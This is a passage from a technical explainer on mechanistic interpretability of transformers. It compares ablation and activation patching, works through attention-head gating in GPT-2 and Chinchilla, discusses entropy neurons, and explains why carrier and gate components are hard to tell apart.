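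Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At this position, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject. But the noise degrades all the information about the subject at once, so a successful restoration does not show which piece of information the restored state carried.

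### What to put in a component's place

Researchers who ablate a component commonly replace its value with zero, its average over a set of inputs (mean ablation), or its value on another input drawn at random (resample ablation). Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that all three exaggerate how much a component matters, because replacing a value can do harm in two ways.

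Replacing a component's value can have two effects, called deletion and spoofing, and only deletion reflects what the component was contributing. In deletion, later layers no longer receive the information the component held about the current input. In spoofing, the new value inserts misleading information, which may make the model treat the input as if it were a different one or give later layers a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

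Their remedy, optimal ablation, replaces the component with the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}_A(X,a),\, \mathcal{M}(X)\big)\big]$$

Here M(X) is the model's normal prediction on input X, M_A(X, a) is its prediction with component A set to a, and the loss L measures how far apart the two are. The experimenter usually finds a\* by starting from the average and improving it with gradient descent. Like any constant, a\* contains no information about the current input, so using it deletes as much information as using zero. No ablation with a value chosen independently of the input can do less damage, because inserting random values gives an average of the damage from many constants, and an average cannot be lower than its lowest member. If another such method does more damage, the excess must come from spoofing.

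Li and Janson found a large excess on the task that Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small, completing a sentence with the right one of two names. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11 per cent of the loss under zero ablation, 18 per cent of that under resampling and 33 per cent of that under mean ablation. They also repeated causal tracing with an optimal constant in place of the noise. The largest effect for a group of five attention layers at the last token rose from 20.2 to 42.6 per cent of the lost probability, while the average for groups around layers 15 to 23 fell from 7.0 to 1.7 per cent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes optimal ablation among its ways of finding the parts of a model that perform a task.

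Spoofing can make an irrelevant component look like a gate. Take the network y = g × c from before, in which the carrier c copies the input and the gate g stays at 1, and add a bystander n:

$$y = g \times c \times r(n)$$

The value of n varies between 4 and 6 for reasons unrelated to the task. The function r is 1 whenever n is at least 4, so n makes no difference to the output on any real input. But training never exposed the later layers to n = 0, where r happens to be 0. As with a gate, setting n to zero therefore removes the whole effect of the input, while patching n between the clean and corrupted runs changes nothing.

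The share of the input's effect that each ablation eliminates, when applied in both runs, is:

| Inserted value | Carrier c | Gate g | Bystander n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average over the task's inputs | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimal constant | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Value from an input on which the gate is closed | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Zero ablation gives all three components the same score. Optimal ablation correctly scores the bystander as unimportant, but it scores the gate as unimportant too, because the least damaging constant for a gate that is always open is its open value. Distinguishing the gate from the bystander requires substituting a value from an input that closes the gate. This substitution is spoofing by Li and Janson's definition, since it makes the model treat one input like another. Spoofing contaminates a measurement of how much information a component holds, but it is the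 intervention needed to find gates.

Li and Janson acknowledge two further limits of optimal ablation. Some components may have no neutral value, so even the best constant distorts the computation in the layers that receive it. A constant chosen to preserve performance may also activate a mechanism that the model did not previously rely on for the task.

### Multipliers that belong to the experimenter

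Ablation can be partial. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) multiply each attention head's output by its own number, from 0 (a zero ablation) to 1 (no change). They keep the model's weights frozen and adjust these numbers to make its predictions on a task as good as possible.

A multiplier could end up near 1 because the head is useful, or because nothing pushed it down. Nam and colleagues therefore fit the multipliers without any push, and then refit them twice from that starting point, once with a slight push towards 1 and once with a slight push towards 0. A head whose multiplier stays high even under the push towards 0 is facilitating. A head whose multiplier stays low even under the push towards 1 is interfering. If the multiplier simply follows the push, the head is irrelevant. With G⁺ for the multiplier under the upward push and G⁻ for the multiplier under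 the downward push, the three scores are

$$\text{facilitating} = G^-, \qquad \text{interfering} = 1 - G^+, \qquad \text{irrelevant} = G^+(1 - G^-)$$

The "gates" in the method's name are controls that the experimenter attaches to the model, not parts of the model's own workings, so fitting one to a head does not test whether the head gates anything. In the parcel network, the method would label both the copier and the switch as facilitating, because removing either one makes the answer disappear. Likewise, an interfering head could be a carrier that transmits a wrong answer or a gate that suppresses the right one. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their method identifies which heads matter but not why they matter or what they compute.

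Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics, syntax and common-sense questions. Ablating heads in order of their scores changed performance in the predicted directions. About 63 to 65 per cent of heads were labelled irrelevant to syntax and common sense, compared with 39 per cent for mathematics. However, the labels varied with the random seed. Across ten fits, 84 per cent of heads were facilitating or interfering at least once, but on syntax fewer than 2 per cent were facilitating every time. Nam and colleagues infer that a model contains several overlapping sets of heads that can each do the task, so whether a head helps depends on which others are active.

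Heads that patching had identified as mediators also scored higher on facilitation than other heads, when each head received its best score over repeated fits. A high facilitation score does not imply that patching will identify a head as a mediator, because the head could be a gate, or could carry information that the patching contrast leaves unchanged.

In a variant of the method, Nam and colleagues fitted one set of multipliers to preserve the model's ability to learn a task from examples while removing its ability to follow a written instruction. They tested the multipliers on turning singular words into plurals, a task they had left out of the fitting. Accuracy fell from 98 to 92 per cent with examples and from 98 to 0 per cent with instructions. This identifies heads needed for only one format, but it does not separate those that transmit the instruction from those that respond to it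 by controlling other heads.

### When ablation and patching point to different layers

TabPFN is a transformer for tables. It takes rows with known answers and predicts the answer for a new row. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), zeroing the MLP in any of the first twelve blocks lowered its average classification score from 0.874 to 0.415. If every block appears indispensable, ablation does little to distinguish their roles.

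In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared ablation with patching on the heads that handle attention between columns in TabPFN-2.5. The model's regression version has 18 layers, each with three of these heads. To patch, they used data where the answer is a × b + c, corrupted the input by shifting feature values, and restored one head at a time to its clean output. They also ablated the heads one at a time.

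| | Largest patching effect | Largest ablation effect |
|---|---|---|
| Head 0 | 0.228σ, layer 13 | 0.015σ, layer 13 |
| Head 1 | 0.196σ, layer 12 | 0.016σ, layer 12 |
| Head 2 | 0.228σ, layer 6 | 0.076σ, layer 0 |

The two methods give the same layer for heads 0 and 1, but layers six apart for head 2. Gupta and colleagues describe this as a difference between where the head is most necessary and where restoring it helps most.

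However, every layer has a "head 2", and in a standard transformer each layer's heads have their own weights, so head 2 in layer 0 and head 2 in layer 6 are different components. The results show that ablation and patching rank these components differently, not that one component is necessary in one place and sufficient in another. Such differences are common when some components matter for reasons other than carrying the contrast.

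The head in layer 0 could be a gate that the shift in the input barely affects, or it could supply a constant that the prediction needs on every input. It could also have no role in the prediction, if its ablation had an effect only because the replacement value gave later layers misleading information. This last possibility, called spoofing, is hard to rule out because the paper does not state which value replaced the ablated heads. A small ablation effect does not show that the head in layer 6 is unimportant, since the replacement value may have been close to the normal one, or later layers may have compensated for the loss.

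The pattern also changed on a second dataset, where the answer is the square of the sum of 50 features. Ablating head 2 had its largest effect in layer 16, at 0.074σ, with another peak of 0.066σ in layer 0. Restoring head 2's clean output in layer 13 moved the prediction further from the clean one. Gupta and colleagues caution that two synthetic datasets cannot establish general properties of the model.

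To test whether the head in layer 0 is a gate, an experimenter could first rule out an offset by ablating the head in both the clean and the corrupted run. The experimenter could then replace the ablated value with the head's output on other real tables. A bystander would no longer matter after this change, but a gate would still matter when the values came from tables on which it is closed.

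## Heads that copy, heads that direct attention and neurons that rescale, from 2021

Patching and ablation usually treat an attention head as a single unit. Looking inside the head makes it easier to tell carriers from gates, because a head multiplies two quantities and other components can change either one.

### Where a head looks and what it moves

A head working at position t computes a list of numbers called a query from the residual stream at t. For each position s up to and including t, it computes two more lists, a key and a value. How well the query matches a key gives that position a score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1:

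$$
\text{score}_s = \frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A_s = \frac{e^{\text{score}_s}}{\sum_r e^{\text{score}_r}}, \qquad h = \sum_s A_s v_s
$$

Here d is the length of the query, v_s is the value at position s as it enters the residual stream, and h is what the head adds to the stream at t. Elhage and colleagues split the head into a query-key part, which produces the weights A, and an output-value part, which produces the values v.

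Write A and v for the clean run and A′ and v′ for the corrupted run. The change in the head's output then splits exactly:

$$
h - h' = \underbrace{\sum_s A'_s (v_s - v'_s)}_{\text{change from values}} + \underbrace{\sum_s (A_s - A'_s)\, v'_s}_{\text{change from weights}} + \underbrace{\sum_s (A_s - A'_s)(v_s - v'_s)}_{\text{interaction}}
$$

Inserting only the clean values into the corrupted run changes h by the first sum, and inserting only the clean weights changes it by the second. The interaction appears only where both the values and the weights change. The split is exact for the head's output but not for the logits, because the later layers are nonlinear.

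An earlier component that changes a head's values supplies some of the content the head moves, so it can carry that content. One that changes the query or the keys affects how much of each position's content the head moves, so it gates that content. It may still carry other information, which the query or key depends on.

Because the weights add up to 1, lowering the weight on one position raises the weight on others. With two positions and equal scores, each weight is 0.5. If one score falls by 2, its weight drops to 0.12 and the other rises to 0.88. A component can therefore promote one name just by lowering the attention on another.

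### One change in the output, two routes

In the task that Wang and colleagues studied, the choice of contrast determines which route carries the effect. The clean sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the model should continue with "Mary". Heads called name movers copy the name. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a name mover at the last word puts an attention weight of 0.8 on the first name and 0.2 on the second, and that full attention on "Mary" would raise the logit difference between Mary and John by 5, while full attention on "John" would lower it by 5. The head then contributes 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 to the logit difference.

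There are three natural ways to corrupt the sentence:

| Corrupted sentence | From values | From weights | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary and John … Mary gave" | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| "John and Mary … Mary gave" | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| "John and Mary … John gave" | −6 | −6 | 12 | 0 |

If only the repeated name changes, as in "Mary and John … Mary gave", the values at the first two names stay the same, because the model reads from left to right and those names come before the change. The whole effect therefore has to pass through the attention weights. A component that directs the name mover's attention is then a carrier, and patching misses the components that supply "Mary" because their state is the same in both runs.

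If the two names trade places throughout, as in "John and Mary … Mary gave", the repeated name is still the second one, so in this simplified example the attention weights stay the same and the effect passes through the values. Patching now misses the component that directs attention, which acts as a gate. With "John and Mary … John gave", the values and the attention weights both change a lot, but the total effect is zero because the answer is still "Mary".

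### Tracing the circuit backwards

GPT-2 small prefers the right name in 99.3 per cent of these sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues explain most of this with a circuit of 26 heads, which works in three steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position to the stream. Induction heads supply the same information in a different way. A previous token head first copies information about "John" to the word after it, and an induction head at the second "John" then attends to that word.
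2. At the last word, S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and pick up this information.
3. Also at the last word, name mover heads attend to the names and copy what they find. The S-inhibition heads change their queries so that they attend less to "John", which leaves more attention for "Mary".

Wang and colleagues found these heads by starting at the logits and working backwards with path patching, which tests the connection from one head, the sender, to a chosen receiver. They paired each sentence with a new one containing three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". No name repeats in the new sentence, so it lacks the information needed for the task. The procedure is a form of noising:

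1. Run the model on both sentences and save the activations.
2. Run the original sentence again, but give the sender its output from the new sentence. Hold every other head at its original output, and let the MLPs recompute.
3. Record what the receiver's input would be in this run. The input might be a name mover's query.
4. Run the original sentence once more, replace only the receiver's input with the recorded one, and let everything after it compute as usual.
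5. Measure how far the logit difference falls.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 stops the sender from reaching the receiver through a third head.

With the final residual stream as the receiver, only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect on the logits. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head) caused a large drop in the logit difference. These heads, the name movers, put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the right name. To check that they copy, Wang and colleagues took the stream at a name's position and passed it through only the output-value part of each head. For the name movers, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of whichever name they attend to.

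Four heads in layers 7 and 8 had a clear effect through the name movers' queries. Patching all four together moved the name movers' attention away from "Mary" and towards the first "John", so Wang and colleagues called them S-inhibition heads.

They did not patch into the name movers' values because these heads seem simply to copy the tokens they attend to. The S-inhibition heads in the circuit could not have supplied the name through those values, since they write at the last word, and nothing written there can reach the value at "Mary", several words earlier. If the S-inhibition heads had written the name straight to the output, they would have stood out when the logits were the receiver.

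Among the inputs to the S-inhibition heads, the values mattered most. Patching into them revealed two duplicate token heads and two induction heads, and patching into the induction heads' keys then revealed the previous token heads. The information that John is repeated thus enters the S-inhibition heads through their values and passes into the name movers' queries. The S-inhibition heads carry this information and use it to gate the names.

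The circuit is incomplete. With average values in place of all other heads, it reaches 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues also searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, and found some with a gap of up to 3.09. Backup heads that take over when the name movers fail account for part of the difficulty.

Their ablations also show how to choose an average that removes a gating signal. Every sentence in the task repeats a name, so averaging a head's activations over those sentences would preserve the signal that a name was repeated. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names.

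### Exchanging the signals

Path patching shows that the S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend. To find out what the heads transmit, Wang and colleagues kept the original sentence but replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. The alterations separated the signal for the position of the first "John" from the signal for the identity of the repeated name.

| Identity of the repeated name | Original position | Inverted position |
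|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random, unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The entries are average logit differences, so a negative number means the model now favours "John". In the middle row, which is the most informative, the S-inhibition heads' outputs come from sentences that mention neither Mary nor John. The model still favours "Mary" by 2.45 when the position is the original one, but favours "John" by 1.96 when it is inverted. The outputs can therefore determine which name the model writes without containing information about either, which would be impossible if the S-inhibition heads supplied the name.

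The logit difference falls from top to bottom in both columns, so the identity signal does have an effect. The heads carry some information about which name is repeated, and the name movers use it to avoid that name. Wang and colleagues fit all six results with 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the identity signal. Each signal is 1 when original and −1 when inverted, and the identity signal is 0 when random. The average error is 7 per cent of the original logit difference.

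If the gate works by detecting repetition, repeating "Mary" as well should weaken the model's preference for her name. Wang and colleagues inserted an extra sentence about Mary between the two clauses. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model preferred "John" 23 per cent of the time. An extra sentence about John left the difference at 3.64, so the added text alone does not explain the fall. They concede that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

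*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 wrongly says that the S-inhibition heads "actively suppress" the subject's logit. That description fits heads 10.7 and 11.10, which write against the names they attend to. The S-inhibition heads lower John's logit only indirectly, by reducing how much the name movers copy the name, so they would not lower it in a sentence where no name mover was active.

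### Choosing a letter in Chinchilla

The same arrangement appears in a much larger model. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers of 64 heads each. The model had to answer multiple-choice questions with the letter of the right option, from A to D.

They measured two effects for the components that contribute most to the logits. The direct effect is what a component's own output adds to the correct letter's logit, not counting its effects through later layers. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the component's output is replaced with its output on another question and the later layers recompute. Head 18 in layer 24 (L24 H18) had a large total effect and a small direct one.

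This gap shows that L24 H18 works through later components, but not whether it supplies them with content or directs their attention. To find out, Lieberum and colleagues studied what they call correct letter heads, which attend from the last token to the letter of the right option and copy it. They patched the paths from earlier components into these heads' queries and measured attention instead of logits. L24 H18 had the most notable and consistent effect. It attends to the text of the right option, so it appears to carry information about which option is right and thereby determine which letter the correct letter heads copy.

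The letter itself comes from other components. Lieberum and colleagues calculated what the correct letter heads would write if they attended fully to one letter, and traced this content to many MLPs at the letters' positions. These MLPs contribute the same content whichever option is right, so patching between two questions with different right answers would miss them, just as patching misses the source of "Mary" when only the repeated name changes.

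The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Lieberum and colleagues have no satisfying explanation for this, but they suggest that later layers may weaken logits that are too strong. They also held the model's final normalisation fixed when calculating direct effects, which can matter for components that act through it.

### Moving a gate on a different task

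If S-inhibition heads are gates, they should be able to direct copying on tasks that don't involve names. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick tested this in GPT-2 Medium in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023). They first found a similar circuit for names in this model, then compared it with the circuit for the Colored Objects task. A Colored Objects prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and ask for the colour of the pencil.

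Of the 32 most important heads, 25 (78 per cent) were the same for both tasks. The mover heads, which copy the answer, were mostly the same, but different heads directed them. On Colored Objects, content gatherer heads pass on which object the question is about, and this directs the mover heads' attention. When Merullo and colleagues blocked the content gatherer heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6 to 35 per cent, close to chance among three colours. Blocking randomly chosen heads in the same layers left accuracy at 49.9 per cent.

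The three inhibition heads were active on this task too, but they spread their attention over all the colours, right and wrong. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and one negative mover head to attend only to the wrong colours. A negative mover head directly lowers the logit of whatever it attends to.

| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head only | 78.1% |
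| Inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| Both | 93.7% |

The mover heads' attention is better evidence than the accuracies that the inhibition heads act as gates. After the intervention on the inhibition heads, the movers attended less to the wrong colours, their attention to the right colour stayed high or rose, and their contribution to the right answer's logit roughly tripled. The accuracies alone do not show gating, because the negative mover head produced a similar gain by writing to the logits. One inhibition head also affects the logits directly, but Merullo and colleagues judge this effect too small to explain the gain.

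The rise in accuracy shows that the mover heads respond to the inhibition signal on text quite unlike the sentences with names. It does not show that GPT-2 Medium could have solved the task by itself, because the experimenters used the right answer to decide which colours the heads should attend to.

### Gates that decide what to store and what to read

A component can redirect attention by changing a query, which alters how one position distributes its attention across all positions, or by changing a key, which alters how much attention one position receives from every later query.

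Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, found both in a small transformer trained on a working memory test. The model has two layers of two heads each and no MLPs. It reads groups of tokens, each containing an instruction ("store" or "ignore"), one of two registers, and a symbol. For each group, it must predict whether the symbol matches the one currently held in that register. A "store" instruction replaces the old symbol with the new one, and an "ignore" instruction leaves the register unchanged.

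The first layer condenses each group into a single position. The second layer then attends mainly to the group that last filled the relevant register. Groups marked "store" received 86.8 per cent of the second layer's attention, and those marked "ignore" received 0.4 per cent.

Traylor and colleagues tested the keys by changing "store" to "ignore" in the group that the model needed and patching only that group's second-layer keys. In every test sequence, attention moved away from the group and the prediction changed to fit the altered sequence. To test the queries, they changed the register named in the current group and patched only the query. In every case, attention moved to the group holding the other register.

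In neuroscience, an input gate controls what enters working memory and an output gate controls what is read from it. Traylor and colleagues compare the keys to input gates and the queries to output gates. Patching either the keys or the queries leaves the stored symbols unchanged but changes which of them reaches the answer. The instruction gates the symbol, and changing the instruction affects the answer through the key.

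Traylor and colleagues trained 20 more models on the same task with different random starting values, and not all of them developed these gates. Five reached perfect accuracy, and the other 15 reached between 94 and 99.99 per cent. Three of the perfect models passed both patching tests completely before halfway through training, but many of the imperfect ones failed them, with scores as low as 49 per cent. High accuracy on a task that seems to require gating therefore doesn't show that a model has gates of this form.

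### Neurons that turn everything down

Attention is not the only place where a transformer multiplies signals. Before computing the logits, models such as GPT-2 normalise the final residual stream by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Leaving out some details, the logits are

$$
\text{logits} = W_U\,\frac{x - m(x)}{\sigma(x)}
$$

where x is the final stream, m(x) is its mean, σ(x) is its standard deviation and W_U is the matrix that converts the stream into token scores. Suppose a neuron adds a large vector to x in a direction that W_U maps to almost nothing. The vector has no direct effect on any token's score, but it raises σ(x), which shrinks all the logits by the same factor.

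For example, suppose the scores before division are 8 for Mary and 4 for Paul. If σ is 2, the logits are 4 and 2, and the model gives Mary about 7.4 times the probability of Paul. If the neuron raises σ to 4, the logits are 2 and 1, and the ratio falls to about 2.7. Mary is still the prediction, but the model's probabilities are more spread out. Entropy measures this spread, so neurons that change it in this way are called entropy neurons. They gate every signal in the stream rather than carrying a particular one.

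Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, exposed this mechanism by freezing the scale. They ablated one neuron at a time by setting it to its average, and measured how much the model's prediction loss changed. In the first version of the experiment, the normalisation responded to the ablation as usual. In the second, σ kept the value it had before the ablation. Write L for the loss, x for the original stream and x⁻ for the stream after the ablation, both with their means subtracted:

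$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect} &= \mathbb{E}\,\Big|\,L\big(x/\sigma(x)\big) - L\big(x^-/\sigma(x^-)\big)\Big|\\
\text{direct effect} &= \mathbb{E}\,\Big|\,L\big(x/\sigma(x)\big) - L\big(x^-/\sigma(x)\big)\Big|
\end{aligned}
$$

For 100 randomly chosen neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small, the total and direct effects did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, the total effect was much larger, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of it. The model's weights fit this explanation. W_U almost erases about a dozen directions in the 768-dimensional stream, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively in those directions. Stolfo and colleagues found such neurons in models from several other families, including Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

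The method relies on a neuron's activation varying between tokens, so it would miss one that turned every prediction down by the same amount.

To study what entropy neurons do, Stolfo and colleagues fed GPT-2 small sequences of 100 tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. On the second pass the model can copy from the first, and it becomes very confident. When they stopped one entropy neuron's activation from rising above its first-pass average, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70 per cent. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly increases the loss on correct predictions and reduces it on confidently wrong ones. Disabling one of the induction heads that detect repetition considerably lowered the neuron's activation, so repetition drives both the copying and the neuron that moderates its effect.

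Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit according to how common the token is. These neurons change the model's confidence too, but they do so by adding directly to the logits, so they resemble an offset more than a gate.

### What disappears when attention is frozen

Stolfo and colleagues identify an entropy neuron by the gap between a frozen run and an unfrozen one, so a method that uses only the frozen run can't identify one this way.

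In 2025, Anthropic researchers introduced attribution graphs, which describe how learned features affect one another and the output on a single prompt. To build a graph, researchers replace the model's MLPs with a separately trained network whose features are easier to interpret, then freeze the attention weights and normalisation scales at their values from that prompt. This makes the paths between features linear, so each arrow in the graph can have a definite size and the contributions to a feature add up.

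With the attention weights frozen, A and A′ are equal, and the change in a head's output reduces to

$$
h - h' = \sum_s A_s\,(v_s - v'_s)
$$

The frozen calculation leaves out both the change from weights and the interaction. In the invented example where only the repeated name changes, the whole effect of 6 passed through the weights, so the frozen calculation gives zero. A graph for the sentence about Mary and John could show the name "Mary" moving from its position to the output through a name mover with a weight of 0.8, but it would not show that the S-inhibition heads are the reason for that weight. Gates of this kind appear in the graph only as fixed numbers on its arrows. The frozen scale hides an entropy neuron in the same way.

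To recover these gates, researchers have to explain the attention scores. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, do this in terms of interactions between features, and add the results to attribution graphs. The form of the score makes such an explanation possible. Suppose the stream at the query's position is a sum of features f_i with strengths a_i, and the stream at the key's position is a sum of features g_j with strengths b_j. With the normalisation before the head held fixed, the score is

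$$
\text{score} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\; f_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, g_j
$$

where W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term pairs one feature at the reading position with one at the position being read. For a name mover, one pair might be "the second name is repeated" at the last word and "this is the second name" at "John", with a negative contribution to the score.

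Lieberum and colleagues applied a simpler split of this kind to the correct letter heads. They wrote each query and each key as an average plus a deviation, so the score is a sum of four products. Only the product of the two deviations identified the right letter, so neither the query nor the key was informative without the other. Three dimensions of the queries and keys preserved the heads' performance on questions lettered A to D. With random letters, the same three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss, so these dimensions represent more than an option's place in the list.

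More recent methods look for these dimensions systematically. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* divides the space shared by queries and keys into a few interpretable parts. Some represent categories of meaning, and others represent binding, which links items that belong together. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) search for the low-dimensional features written by earlier components that cause a head to attend to a token.

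A pair of features can change attention scores without changing the output, so explaining a score is not enough to explain the output. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so a pair that adds 3 to every position's score leaves the attention weights unchanged. Even when the weights do change, the output stays the same if attention only moves between positions with identical values. To find how much a pair of features affects the output, a researcher has to follow its effect from the scores to the weights and multiply the change in weights by the values.

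It is also hard to divide credit between paired features. Removing either one removes the whole term, as with the gate and the carrier in y = g × c, so adding the effects of the two removals would count the term twice.

The comparison that revealed entropy neurons can also test an explanation of attention. In the sentence about Mary and John, an experimenter could patch the S-inhibition heads twice, once with the name movers' attention weights frozen and once with the weights free to change. If the S-inhibition heads act only by redirecting the name movers' attention, the patch should change the name movers' output only when the weights are free to change.

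## How shared inputs confound the two roles

Many inputs change a carrier and a gate together, which makes their effects hard to tell apart. Neuroscientists have a similar problem with common input, where one source drives several neurons at once. In the experiments on attention heads, the clearest results came from contrasts that changed either the name or the signal directing attention to it, but not both.

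### Common input in the brain

Suppose an animal presses a lever whenever a light comes on, and the light drives two neurons. One acts on the muscles through other neurons, while the other has no influence on the lever. Both fire whenever the animal presses, so in a recording they show the same correlation with behaviour.

Jones and Kording (2019), in *Quantifying the role of neurons for behavior is a mediation question*, argue that claims about what neurons "encode" or "represent" are usually claims about mediation, which most experiments cannot support. If the stimulus s, the recorded activity r and the behaviour b were the only variables, a recording would be enough to calculate the neuron's effect on behaviour:

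$$\text{effect of } r \text{ on } b = \frac{\text{Cov}(s,b)}{\text{Cov}(s,r)}$$

Cov stands for covariance, a measure of how much two quantities vary together. Suppose both neurons fire at a rate equal to s, and the force on the lever is twice the rate of the neuron that drives it. The formula correctly gives 2 for that neuron. It also gives 2 for the other neuron, whose real effect is zero, because the formula is valid only if the stimulus affects the behaviour solely through the neuron being tested. Researchers usually record only a tiny fraction of an animal's neurons, so they can't rule out other routes, and Jones and Kording warn that the resulting estimates can be arbitrarily wrong.

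They list four kinds of evidence that together make mediation more believable:

- Correlation: the neuron's activity is related to the stimulus and the behaviour.
- Necessity: the behaviour disappears when the experimenter inactivates the neuron.
- Sufficiency: the behaviour occurs when the experimenter activates the neuron.
- Exclusion: the same activity does not appear in parallel streams.

A recording can establish correlation, and can test exclusion if it covers the parallel streams. Testing necessity and sufficiency requires intervention. Jones and Kording say that experiments combining all four are rare and generally not feasible in mammals.

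Inactivating the idle neuron would leave the lever pressing intact, so an intervention is enough to identify it. A gate is harder to identify. Suppose the light still drives both neurons, but the second now lets the first one's signal through to the muscles. Inactivating either neuron stops the behaviour, and activating either one alone doesn't produce it. Each neuron's activity also appears in the other, so both fail the exclusion test. The carrier and the gate therefore get the same result on all four tests.

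### When both factors follow the input

Researchers can record and set every unit of an artificial network, which removes the problem of unrecorded neurons. It does not remove the problem of the gate. In the earlier network y = g × c, the gate stayed open whatever the input was. Now let both components copy the input:

$$y = g \times c, \qquad g = x, \qquad c = x$$

The input is again 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the total effect is 1. There are four ways to patch a single component:

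| Run | g | c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, unpatched | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted, unpatched | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean, with c corrupted | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean, with g corrupted | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with c clean | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with g clean | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Noising either component lowers the output by 1, and denoising either restores none of it. The two noising effects add up to 2, twice the total effect, but noising both together lowers the output by only 1. The interaction term is 1 for each component, and the four-way decomposition also gives identical results for both.

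Ablation can't tell g and c apart either. Setting either one to 0 in both runs removes the whole effect, and setting either to 0.5 leaves half of it. No other intervention on these two components can separate them, because swapping g and c leaves the formula unchanged. Whether a factor is a gate or a carrier depends on which features of the input it follows, not on the multiplication itself, and here both follow the same feature.

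In an attention head, the weight and the value are easy to tell apart, but when a contrast moves both from 0 to 1, the effect still can't be divided between them. It is entirely an interaction, because the product of the weight and the value stays at 0 unless both change.

### Varying content and presence separately

When one text contains something and another doesn't, the two often differ in two features at once. Suppose the switch in the parcel example responds to whether the text contains a name. Replacing "The parcel is for Mary" with "The parcel is for export" turns the switch off and also removes the name that the copier would transmit.

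To separate the components, let c follow a content feature, which is 1 for Mary and −1 for Paul, and let g follow a presence feature, which is 1 or 0. The output is still g × c. In the clean run both features are 1, so the output is 1. The results depend on which feature the corrupted run changes:

| Feature changed | Total effect | Noising c | Denoising c | Noising g | Denoising g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
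| Content only | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Presence only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Changing only the content shows that c carries content, and changing only the presence shows that g carries presence. The gate is therefore also a carrier here, as the switch was in the parcel example when the instruction changed.

When both features change, the scores are much harder to interpret. Noising c lowers the metric by twice the total effect, because it sends Paul's name through an open gate. Denoising g has a negative effect because it opens the gate in a run where the content is still Paul. An experimenter who only noised would rank the carrier above the gate, and one who only denoised would conclude that the carrier has no effect.

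In this network, the experimenter can change presence without changing content. This is often impossible in ordinary text, because removing a name also removes the content that should be held constant. One remedy is crossed patching, which combines the gate's state from one run with the carrier's state from another.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues prove that the interaction term is zero whenever the contrast leaves either the component or its bypass unchanged. This is why noising and denoising agree in the first two rows of the table. However, a narrow contrast can hide components that matter. On the task with Mary and John, when the sentence is replaced with one that contains three unrelated names, one induction head has the second-largest noising effect of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. If the contrast only exchanges the two names, both sentences contain the repetition that induction heads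 detect, and all four induction heads fall outside the top 26.

### A variable on two routes

Suppose an early component w copies x, and both g and c read from w. To find how much of the effect passes through c alone, an experimenter has to give c the clean value of w and g the corrupted value, which in effect requires w to have two values at once. The causal inference literature calls such a variable a recanting witness, after a witness who gives one account and then retracts it.

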